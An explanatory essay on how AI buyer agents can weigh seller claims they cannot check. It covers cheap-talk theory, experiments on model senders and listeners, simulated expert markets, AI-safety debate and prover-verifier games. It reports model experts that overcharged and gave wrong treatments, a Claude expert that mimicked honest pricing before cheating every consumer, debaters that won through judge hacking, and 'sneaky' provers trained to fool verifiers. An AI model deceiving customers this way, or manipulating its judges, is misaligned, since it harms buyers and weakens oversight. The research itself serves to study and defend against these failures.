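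Rough statements can still be believable. With a bias of 12, the most informative arrangement has two messages, "low" for qualities below 26 and "high" for everything above. The receiver estimates 13 after the first message and 63 after the second. A sender with a product of quality exactly 26 wants the receiver to believe 38, which is 25 points from either estimate, so either message suits that sender equally well. A sender with a worse product prefers to say "low" and one with a better product prefers to say "high", so neither gains by lying.

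With more than two messages, each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. The intervals must fit between 0 and 100, so a larger bias leaves room for fewer of them. Seven fit when the bias is 1 point, four when it is 4, and three when it is 8. At 25 points or more, only one interval remains, and the message carries no information.

A seller that wants the highest possible price for every laptop, good or bad, is in this last position. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that when what a seller wants doesn't depend on the facts, claims without evidence cannot credibly convey information. A shop that pays for returns shares more of its customers' interests. It would rather not sell a small laptop bag to somebody who needs a large one, so a buyer agent can give more weight to its advice on size than to its praise of the leather.

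Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the sender's role and collected 39,569 messages. The instructions stated the true quality, the bias and the payoffs. In the main conditions, the models added their bias to the true quality and reported the sum rather than sending rough messages. With a bias of 1 point, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.2 points of that sum.

These reports conveyed much more information than cheap-talk theory allows. With a bias of 12, they removed about 82% of the uncertainty about quality, compared with 18% in the best cheap-talk arrangement. The averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which often failed to follow the required format. The results were almost the same when the prompt asked the models to maximize their own payoff as when it stressed honesty.

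A buyer agent can easily correct for this kind of exaggeration if it knows the bias. If a seller agent always adds 12 points, the buyer agent subtracts 12. In practice, the buyer agent would have to estimate the bias by comparing the seller's earlier claims with what customers received. The seller could also change its behaviour. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the theory permits, the newer reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages. These models could communicate strategically when prompted, so a business might get more strategic messages just by rewriting its agent's instructions.

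### Whether language models discount bad advice

The experiment with senders does not show how language models behave as listeners. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on three tasks. In the shopping task, the model saw four real listings for the same item from Facebook Marketplace or Kijiji, a Canadian classified-advertising site. One was a scam that the site later removed. The model had to pick the best genuine deal, with or without an adviser's suggestion.

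The adviser was another language model, GPT-5, which had access to the right answer. Its hidden instructions were to help in some runs, and in others to steer the agent away from the best choice or towards the worst one. Bad advice reduced the success rate in the shopping task by an average of 46 percentage points. The effect is large, but the task had only 10 sets of listings, and the adviser was a third party rather than the seller.

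The models could often recognize the bad advice. In a separate version, the researchers asked them to rate the suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). On average, every model rated harmful suggestions negatively and helpful ones positively. Much of the failure therefore came after the judgement, when the models had to act on it.

Robinson and colleagues built a program around the model to make this connection. It prompts for a rating of each suggestion and uses Bayes' rule to update an estimate of how useful the adviser is. It then compares that estimate with the model's own ability at the task to determine whether to follow the advice. The program restored performance to roughly the level the models had without an adviser, while keeping most of the benefit of good advice.

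Across all three tasks, good advice raised the average success rate by about 20 points, to 91%. Ignoring every adviser would have prevented the losses from bad advice but also lost these gains. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the least from good advice, about 3 points on average, but bad advice still cut its success rate in a web-browsing task by 75 points.

### A market for expert services

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studied credence claims in simulated markets for expert services, with GPT-5.1 on both sides. Each market had four expert sellers and four consumers.

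Every consumer has a problem that is equally likely to be small or big, and only the experts can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert $2 and solves only small problems. An expensive one costs $6 and solves both. The experts post a price for each treatment, in whole dollars from 1 to 11. A consumer who visits an expert has to accept the treatment and pay, and receives $10 if it solves the problem. A consumer who stays out receives $1.60.

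Erlei and Meub compared three sets of rules. With no institution, an expert can give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Under verifiability, the expert must charge for the treatment actually given. Under liability, the expert must solve the problem but can still overcharge. The table gives the standard prediction for experts who care only about money and compete for customers.

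| Rule | Predicted price, cheap treatment | Predicted price, expensive treatment | Consumer's average income | Expert's average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No institution | Any | $3 | $2 | $1 |
| Verifiability | $3 | $7 | $5 | $1 |
| Liability | Any | $5 | $5 | $1 |

With no institution, consumers should expect to receive the cheap treatment and be charged the higher price. The cheap treatment works half the time, so a visit is worth $5 minus that price on average. Visiting is better than staying out only if the price is $3 or less.

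When treatment is verifiable, a consumer can infer the expert's incentives from the price list. At prices of $3 and $7, the expert earns $1 from either treatment, so the consumer can expect the right one if experts are honest whenever cheating earns them nothing extra. At $4 and $7, the expert earns $2 from the cheap treatment and $1 from the expensive one, so the consumer should expect the cheap treatment every time. The visit is then worth $1 on average to the consumer, which is less than staying out.

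Erlei and Meub also varied the experts' instructions. Some experts had no stated objective (the "default"). Others had to maximize their own payoff, care only about fairness between themselves and the consumer, or maximize the total payoff of both. Consumers couldn't see these instructions.

Most of the one-shot markets without liability collapsed. With no institution, consumers visited only the experts who maximized the total payoff, whose prices averaged $2 and $6. These experts lost money, so a real business could not keep charging those prices. The default and self-interested experts always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, so consumers were right to avoid them.

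But consumers also avoided the fairness-minded experts, who planned mostly honest treatment at average prices of about $4 and $8. An honest expert charging those prices would have given a consumer $4 on average. By staying out, each consumer gave up about $2.40.

Under verifiability, consumers again did not respond to the price lists as the theory predicts. They all visited the default experts, whose average prices of $4 and $7 made cheating profitable, but none visited the self-interested experts, whose average prices of $5 and $9 gave the same $3 profit on both treatments. Their suspicion was justified in this case, because the self-interested experts also planned widespread cheating. Equal profits signal honesty only if the expert prefers to be honest when cheating earns nothing extra, and self-interested GPT-5.1 experts often didn't.

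Every consumer entered under liability. The default and self-interested experts still overcharged, but consumers knew that somebody would solve the problem.

### Repeated visits and reputation

Erlei and Meub then let the same eight agents play for 16 rounds without the liability rule. Prices fell, and consumers returned to the market. With self-interested experts and no institution, almost all consumers participated by the fourth round, even though the experts kept charging the higher price for the cheap treatment.

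The consumers paid attention to the price but not to the incentive it gave sellers to cheat. The price of the expensive treatment settled between about $4 and $6, which was too high for consumers who should have expected cheating. At $4, a visit was worth $1 on average, compared with $1.60 for staying out.

In some of the markets, consumers could recognize the same expert from one round to the next. Each consumer knew only its own history with the expert, so reputation was private. People often reward good treatment, even in games with a known end. In theory, reputation should change nothing in such games, because everyone expects cheating in the last round, therefore also in the one before, and so on back to the start.

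With no institution, four consumers facing self-interested experts earned a total of $160 over 16 rounds without reputation and $55 with it. They would have earned roughly $102 by staying out. With default experts, their total was $103 without reputation and $184 with it.

Reputation probably explains only part of these differences. The self-interested experts gave the cheap treatment in both versions, and consumers paid similar average prices, $3.95 without reputation and $4.11 with it. Consumers' income therefore depended mainly on how many of them happened to have small problems. The chance of a small problem was set at 50% in both versions, but the reported prices, participation and incomes imply that about 69% of the consumers who visited an expert had one without reputation, compared with 48% with it. This difference in small problems accounts for most of the fall from $160 to $55.

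The same calculation accounts for more than half of the gain with default experts, but those experts also behaved better. They gave the right treatment for only about 13% of big problems when consumers could recognize them, compared with almost none otherwise. Consumers did not use what they knew about an expert to punish cheating effectively in either case.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had run almost the same market with people in 2011. With no institution and no reputation, human experts gave the wrong treatment for 73% of big problems, compared with nearly 100% for default GPT-5.1. Verifiability raised efficiency, the share of possible gains from trade achieved, from 13% to 34% in the human markets but lowered it from 47% to 9% in the default AI markets. A rule that helps human customers may therefore do little for AI agents that don't draw the intended conclusion from prices.

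### Markets that mix people and models

An earlier set of one-shot experiments found more extreme distrust. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used the same payoffs with human participants and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. When Claude played both consumer and expert, all consumers visited an expert if the liability rule applied, and none did otherwise.

As with GPT-5.1, much of this distrust was reasonable. Experts without a stated objective cheated often, and self-interested ones always did. But Claude consumers also refused experts who maximized the total payoff under verifiability. These experts earned the same profit from both treatments, offered consumers much more than they would get by staying out, and planned to treat them honestly. These refusals were clearly too sceptical, even though consumers could not see the experts' instructions.

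Human consumers were more trusting, and they earned more by trusting when the experts were also human. With no institution, about two-thirds of human consumers visited a human expert. Around 70% of these experts planned to treat every consumer honestly, although nobody could have punished them for cheating. Four consumers together earned $7.40 on average, compared with $6.40 if all four had stayed out.

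Trusting self-interested Claude experts that acted on behalf of human owners cost consumers money. Only 44% of consumers visited these experts, but that was still too many. The average income of four consumers fell to $3.58, and the Claude experts earned more than human experts had.

Claude could also send a misleading signal of honesty. In one version, Erlei gave the model 300 records of earlier human choices and prices. Under verifiability, it then posted prices of $4 and $8, which gave the same profit on both treatments, as human experts often did. About two-thirds of people visited, the same share as had visited human experts, but Claude gave everyone the cheap treatment. Consumers could infer something about human experts from this pricing habit, but not about this model. A buyer agent that learned its rules of thumb from human markets could make the same mistake.

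### The cost of each error

A buyer's agent needs to discount claims it cannot check enough to discourage fraud, but not so much that it prevents honest trade. The right discount depends on how many sellers are honest and how much the buyer stands to lose.

With prices of $4 and $8 and no institution, a consumer gains $4 on average from an honest expert and loses $3 on average to a cheat, who charges $8 for a treatment that works half the time. Staying out earns $1.60, so visiting is better only if the chance of honesty is above about 66%. A buyer agent would do better to visit if 70% of experts were honest, as in Erlei's human market, and to stay out among self-interested Claude experts.

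This threshold depends on the terms. If the expensive treatment costs $7 instead of $8, an honest visit is worth $4.50 and a dishonest one loses $2, so the agent needs only a 55% chance of honesty to enter. The GPT-5.1 consumers were therefore right to accept more doubt at lower prices, but they entered at prices that were still too high for the amount of cheating they should have expected.

Knowing what the seller agent is trying to achieve could reduce both errors. In another of Erlei's experiments, human experts could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective, and many chose to maximize the total payoff. When consumers could see the objective, these experts won customers from the self-interested ones, and the markets became very efficient even without verifiability or liability. The gains disappeared when the objective was hidden. A seller agent's statement that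 it cares about the customer would not have the same effect, because a self-interested agent can say it too. Erlei suggests that disclosures of an agent's objective may need some regulation before consumers have reason to believe them.

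## Challenging a claim through debate

Discounting a claim lowers its weight without testing it. A buyer agent can also challenge the claim. Even if it can't look the claim up, it may spot a contradiction in the seller's account or name a fact that would settle the matter, and the seller agent then has to respond. AI researchers have studied this kind of exchange, which they call debate, since 2018. Their aim was to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, rather than to check sellers' claims.

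### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Each system answers the same question, and the two then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it until the first agent points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second agent replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when neither agent expects to change the judge's mind again. The judge has to assess only the last point in dispute, without hearing every argument about beaches and weather.

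In theory, debate lets a judge settle questions far too large to answer directly. Suppose an agent states how many prime numbers there are below a million. A judge with no time to count them can ask the agent for the count in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong, and the opponent says which. Repeating this about 20 times narrows the disagreement to a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who hears only one side can settle problems in NP, a class contained in PSPACE.

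Whether debate works in practice depends on the conjecture that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge might learn, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

A small experiment tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge, also a program, saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. It identified 88.9% of the digits after a debate, compared with 59.4% from six random pixels. The debaters could not lie about a pixel and had to name their digit at the start. When the debater arguing for the wrong digit could change its answer during the debate, accuracy fell to 74.4%.

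A seller agent has the same freedom if it can change what it means by "battery at 90%" partway through the debate, so the buyer agent should settle the claim's meaning before arguing.

### Who plays which part in a sale

If the buyer agent advises a person, the seller agent is the proposer, because it makes the claim. The buyer agent is the critic, which examines the claim and may object to it, and the person is the judge.

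A buyer agent can instead decide alone, after listening to the seller agent and perhaps asking it questions. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy and use it as a baseline for debate. One AI system argues a single side, and the judge has no critic to help. Experiments that compare the two therefore indicate how much a judge gains from a critic. A company could also give the deciding agent a critic by having a second model examine the seller's claims before the first one pays.

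In their 2018 game, Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose what to argue for, and the two could even agree. A seller agent, however, will nearly always argue for the sale, whatever the facts. The critic should still be free to agree with the seller, because a critic that objected to every laptop would not help anyone tell good ones from bad. The game also has one winner and one loser, whereas both sides gain when a good laptop sells at a fair price. A buyer agent that tried to win every argument would talk its principal out of good purchases.

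### Evidence hidden from the judge

The early successes came from tasks where the debaters had read something the judge had not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI debaters argue over questions about science-fiction stories. Model judges chose the right one of two answers 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 54% after a consultancy. Human judges did so 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy.

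The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked the genuine quotations. When debaters could not quote, model judges did worse, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judges did best when they saw quotations without any arguments. For a laptop buyer, this favours asking for the battery report rather than an explanation of it.

Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) also found that judges reached more right answers when debaters used the strategies that won most often, again with a text the judges couldn't see. A polished sales pitch may therefore be less dangerous when an equally capable critic can answer it.

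*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy in all of them when the researchers assigned the consultant a side at random. That is a fairly easy test, because the consultant then argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges did clearly better with a debate than unaided only when they could not see the source article. Even then, they did no better than when they read the article themselves.

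When consultants chose which answer to defend, they convinced judges equally often whether they were right or wrong. A seller agent relying on an error in its product database could be just as convincing as one with correct data.

These experiments suggest that debate is a good way to bring hidden evidence to a judge, which is what a shopper needs. But both debaters had the whole text, so if one misquoted the story or left out a passage that hurt its case, the other could quote the original.

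### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied tasks with no hidden evidence. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that software could check. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. In the debates, another copy of that model acted as critic and said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancies were the same except that they had no critic.

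The proposer argued for its own answer rather than an assigned one, and the critic could endorse it. This makes consultancy a stronger alternative to debate than in the earlier experiments. The setup also resembles a sale in which the buyer agent can say that the laptop is fine.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalizes a judge for accepting everything. The F1 score for wrong solutions combines the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected with the share of its rejections that were justified. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for right solutions. If 70 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is only about 41 out of 100.

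Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The table also shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge verified, consultancy | Judge verified, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
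| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges often summarized what each side had said without checking it. Because these two factors were present or absent together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Five pairings are also too few to support a general rule, and the successful ones were the most capable.

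Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. The share they accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right solutions they rejected hardly changed. Accepting a wrong solution is like buying a laptop because of a false claim. Opus 4.5, by contrast, initially rejected too many right solutions, and the biggest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of them. A critic that can agree may therefore also help an overly suspicious buyer, like the simulated consumers who refused honest experts.

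Where debate helped, it raised the judge's score to within 3 points of the critic's, but not clearly above it. This suggests that a shopper who listens to a buyer agent's objections will be about as accurate as the agent.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. When Elasky and colleagues kept only the opening statements, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A second consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems either, because it added advocacy but no independent check. An advising agent might therefore need only one well-founded objection, which would take less work to produce than a long argument and be easier for the shopper to read.

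The agent's objection should be easy for the shopper to verify. For example, the agent could say "The manufacturer lists this model with 8 GB" and link to the page, rather than "This seller looks unreliable", which the shopper would have to take on trust.

### People as judges

When an agent advises on a sale, a person is the judge, and people don't necessarily respond to debates as models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only explored the idea. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

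Human judges were correct 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. In a separate group that dealt with a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the advantage of debate. The debate group began 10 points below the other group and below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be a return towards the average. The two groups' final scores differed by about 9 points, which could be due to chance with 507 participants spread over five experiments. People were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate.

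Their confidence did help predict whether they were right, though. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the question in groups, 61.3% were right after the debate, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An advising agent could ask shoppers how sure they are and look for more evidence if they are unsure.

Results for weaker model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three.

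Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Many of their model judges probably knew the relevant facts from training and so had little to gain. A buyer agent judging whether a particular second-hand laptop has a worn battery can't know the answer from training, so it may gain more from a debate, but only if one of the debaters can supply the missing information.

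Their panels also give some reason to doubt the 2018 conjecture. When the judges were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and discussed the case after the debate, minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often than minority judges who were wrong corrected theirs (25.8% against 17.7% in panels of three). The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models. These discussions were between judges, so they test the conjecture only indirectly, but they show that agreement among copies of one buyer agent is poor evidence for a claim.

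In one-sided conversations, the truth may have no advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models persuaded unsure people equally well with true and false claims. False claims did relatively worse only with people already confident of the truth. Most laptop buyers have no firm opinion about the battery of a machine they have never seen, so they are in the more vulnerable group.

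A critic offers some protection. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o debated by citing reference sources, and a human judge could question either of them. This format resembles an argument over a product page, and debate also outperformed consultancy here.

Debaters can also win by exploiting a judge's errors, which researchers call judge hacking. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read AI debates about detective stories and identify the culprit. The debaters could not invent facts, but in some debates one side used more technical jargon, argued at greater length, relied on logical fallacies or exploited people's tendency to stick with the first thing they hear. These techniques moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used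 them, whether or not that side was right.

Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant effect for any single technique. They also kept only the manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so less carefully chosen rhetoric might have a smaller effect. But a seller agent could make a similar selection by trying many versions of a pitch on many customers and keeping whichever sold best.

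### Arguments too tangled to refute

A dishonest debater can also hide a fatal error in a complicated argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in tests with human judges and debaters, dishonest debaters could often make such an error very hard to locate. This is now known as the obfuscated arguments problem, and they had no solution at the time.

A refurbisher's seller agent might support its claim that all worn parts were replaced by sending a log of 20 repairs, each plausible, and arguing that together they cover everything that wears out. The buyer agent may conclude that one entry is probably false but be unable to identify it. If the debate rules require it to name the faulty entry, it has to guess and will usually lose.

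One remedy is to make the proposer write out the complete argument in a form a person can judge. This prevents the proposer from hiding flaws, but it also removes the main advantage of debate, which is that the judge needs to examine only a small part of the case.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different division of labour. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true, without having to find the flaw. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither side can locate a mistake, the estimator wins.

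In the repair log example, this shifts the burden of proof to the seller. The buyer agent might give every entry an 80% chance of being true. To win, the seller agent has to show that 80% is too low for a particular entry, perhaps by producing the invoice for the fan. This resembles discounting the seller's claims, except that the seller can reply.

In the soundness half of their result, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with not much more computing effort than the prover uses. In the completeness half, an honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly change the conclusion. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

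The repair log is an example of an unstable argument. Suppose the seller's claim is true only if all 20 entries are true, and the entries are independent. If each has a 95% chance of being true, the whole claim has a 36% chance. At 99% each, the chance rises to 82%. Nobody can tell from photographs whether 95% or 99% is right, so an honest refurbisher who relied on the log would lose the debate. A better argument would rest on overlapping evidence, such as a supplier's bill for the parts, a video of the repair and a long test under load, so that a little more doubt about any one item would matter less.

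The proof also assumes that the debate ends in questions the judge can answer correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute over computer code that narrows to which version of a software library is in use. A person can look that up. But a dispute over a laptop may narrow to whether the fan is new, and a shopper 300 miles away can't open the case to check.

### Product claims

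No published experiment appears to have compared debate with consultancy on claims about products. The closest work either has no critic or examines claims only after payment. In *CyberJurors* (2026), language models act as jurors in disputes over second-hand goods bought online and rule for the buyer or the seller. Their instructions are to check whether either side fabricated evidence, and to give the description or inspection report in the chat history more weight than the display photographs. By the time of the dispute, the buyer has the item and can produce their own evidence.

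In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a buyer model and a seller model bargain, and GPT-5.2 then rates the conversation for honesty and credulity. There is no critic during the sale. The shopping test by Robinson and colleagues also had no opponent to answer the dishonest adviser.

Evidence in a sale is also distributed in a way that the debate experiments did not test. Khan and colleagues gave the evidence to both debaters but not to the judge. Elasky and colleagues let everyone see the problem and the proposed solution. In a sale, the seller may be the only party with any evidence, and the critic may know as little as the judge. Irving and colleagues gave the simple example that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed.

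### One laptop, two disputes

In the earlier example of the $480 refurbished laptop, the seller agent claims that the battery holds 90% of its original capacity and that the refurbisher replaced all worn parts. A buyer agent advises a shopper, who decides whether to buy the laptop.

For the battery, the seller agent supplies a test report showing a capacity of 45 watt-hours now and 50 when new. The buyer agent finds the manufacturer's specification, which shows that this model came with a 60 watt-hour battery. It tells the shopper that 45 is only 75% of 60 and links to the specification. The seller agent replies that the refurbisher fitted a smaller replacement battery from another company, which does hold 90% of its own original capacity.

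The shopper now only has to check a specification and a division. Whatever the explanation, the laptop will run for about a quarter less time on a charge than it did when new. The seller's percentage may have been accurate, but it was misleading, and the shopper can ask for a lower price or look elsewhere. Debate worked here because the buyer agent could find a source outside the seller's control.

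The rebuttal was useful too, because it revealed that the battery was not the original. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but everyone in their experiment had the same information, so a rebuttal could add only arguments. Their finding that one objection is enough may not apply to sales, where a seller agent's rebuttal can also add facts.

The dispute over the worn parts goes differently. The buyer agent asks for invoices. The seller agent says that the workshop doesn't keep them, but that a technician replaced the fan, both hinges and the keyboard in March and then ran the machine under load for 48 hours. The buyer agent has never seen the laptop, so it can only point out that nothing supports this account.

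An honest seller with poor records and a liar could both send exactly these messages, so no judge could tell them apart from the transcript, however skilled the critic. Khan and colleagues warned that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which it was right. The shopper would also be comparing a detailed technical account with a bare expression of doubt, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the technical account may have an undeserved advantage.

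The buyer agent can still name the evidence that would settle the question and ask for it. Irving and colleagues described a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If one lies about a pixel's colour, the other can reveal that pixel and win, so a player who leaves it hidden in effect admits that the statement is true. The buyer agent can't reveal the evidence itself, but it can ask the refurbisher to open the case on a video call and report a refusal to the shopper. A refusal is weak evidence, though, if the workshop is busy and refuses everyone who asks.

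If the buyer agent decides alone, the same sale becomes a consultancy. The seller agent presents the battery report, and with no critic to mention the 60 watt-hour specification, the buyer agent has to think to look for it. The company behind the buyer agent could add a separate critic, but the results from Elasky and colleagues suggest that this would help only if the critic were better than the deciding model at spotting false claims, which a second copy of the same model might not be.

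Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring this difference on the intended task before relying on debate. That requires a set of claims known to be true or false. A marketplace could build such a set for battery claims by asking customers to run a capacity test within a week of delivery. To check claims about replaced parts, it would have to pay someone to open the laptops.

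## Training a buyer agent to verify

A marketplace that collected claims known to be true or false could use them to train a buyer agent as well as to test it. Most of the debate experiments used models with no special training for their roles. Researchers who do train models to check claims take many of their ideas from interactive proofs, a part of theoretical computer science that deals with what a weak but honest verifier can learn from a powerful prover it doesn't trust.

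### Questions a liar cannot predict

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a standard example. A prover claims that two networks of dots and lines differ in structure, meaning that no relabelling of the dots would turn one into the other. The verifier can't work this out for large networks, so it secretly picks one at random, shuffles the labels and asks the prover which one it had picked.

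If the networks differ in structure, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they have the same structure, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A lying prover therefore passes one question half the time, but 20 in a row only about once in a million attempts.

This works only if the prover can't see which network the verifier picked. *The Power of Distributed Verifiers in Interactive Proofs* (2018) distinguishes private coins, which are random choices hidden from the prover, from public coins, which the prover can see. Public coins can still be useful if the verifier flips them after the prover has committed to something. For example, a buyer agent could ask a dealer for the serial numbers of 200 laptops and then choose which one the dealer must connect for a live battery test. A dealer who knew the choice in advance could pass the test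 with only one good battery.

A verifier can do even more with two provers. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains that the verifier can check their answers against each other, like a detective questioning suspects who are covering up a crime. A buyer agent could ask the refurbisher which fan it fitted and separately ask the parts supplier which fan it delivered. The two may have agreed on a story beforehand, but they can't coordinate their answers to an unexpected question unless they are in contact during the questioning.

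Some of these guarantees hold even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Others, which *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) calls interactive arguments, hold only against liars with realistic limits on their computing power. The paper also describes "doubly efficient" proofs, in which an honest prover needs only a moderate amount of computing and the verifier needs even less. Commerce would need such proofs because an honest shop must be able to prove its claims without excessive computing.

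Current models often fail at the honest prover's job. Shu and colleagues gave them 100 tasks in which a fixed program acted as the verifier. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 62 on average, including 21 of the 40 that required several rounds of questions. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra completed 41, including 9 of those 40. Some failures came from mishandling the procedure or the tools rather than from a wrong method. A seller agent might fail to prove a true claim for the same reason, which would be a failure of completeness.

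The verifiers in these tasks follow exact rules for what counts as a correct answer. Nobody has such rules for the claim "in good condition", so a buyer agent would have to learn how to check it.

### Prover-verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets up a game in which a neural network learns its own way of checking. A small, trusted verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. A more powerful, untrusted prover earns a reward when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that answer is correct. The prover sends one message before the verifier answers.

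A seller agent that gains from every sale has incentives similar to the prover's. If the claim is true, both sides want the verifier to accept it, so the prover does best to send useful evidence. It does best to mislead the verifier if the claim is false.

The result depends on which player chooses its strategy first. If the prover chooses first, the verifier can look for any difference between messages sent with true claims and those sent with false ones. The prover therefore does best to send messages that carry no information, an outcome Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

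If the verifier goes first, it can commit to a rule such as "I accept a battery claim only after a test that I started", so sellers with good batteries gain by cooperating with the test. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier commits first, before it sees the particular case, the game's equilibria are exactly the outcomes in which the check is complete and sound. In these equilibria, the prover's strategy is its best reply to the verifier's rule, and the verifier chose its rule anticipating that reply.

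When the verifier and prover choose their strategies at the same time, a good check is still an equilibrium, but so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover. In a laptop market, for example, buyer agents might ignore all battery reports. Sellers would then have no reason to produce honest ones, and neither side could fix this alone.

In one experiment, the verifier had to identify the colour of a plus sign hidden in a grid of red and blue cells. It could look at only part of the grid, and the prover suggested where to look. When the plus was the colour the prover was arguing for, the prover learned to send the plus's location. Otherwise, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier learned to reject that patch.

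Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier, trained the prover further, and searched directly for messages that would fool the verifier. The verifier still rejected almost every false claim. Another verifier, which had trained with a prover whose goal was always the correct answer, rejected none. A buyer agent that trained only with honest sellers could be just as easy to fool.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

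*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models from the GPT-4 family that solved grade-school mathematics problems. In the main experiment, the verifier had taken about a thousandth as much computing power to train as the prover.

In each training round, the verifier first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then trained against this verifier in two roles. Both roles earned rewards for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but the "helpful" role's solutions had to be right and the "sneaky" role's had to be wrong. The sneaky solutions became training examples for the next verifier, which learned to reject similar ones.

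Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. Larger verifiers were generally harder to fool, but a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself. The same problem could arise in a sale if the buyer and seller agents run on the same model.

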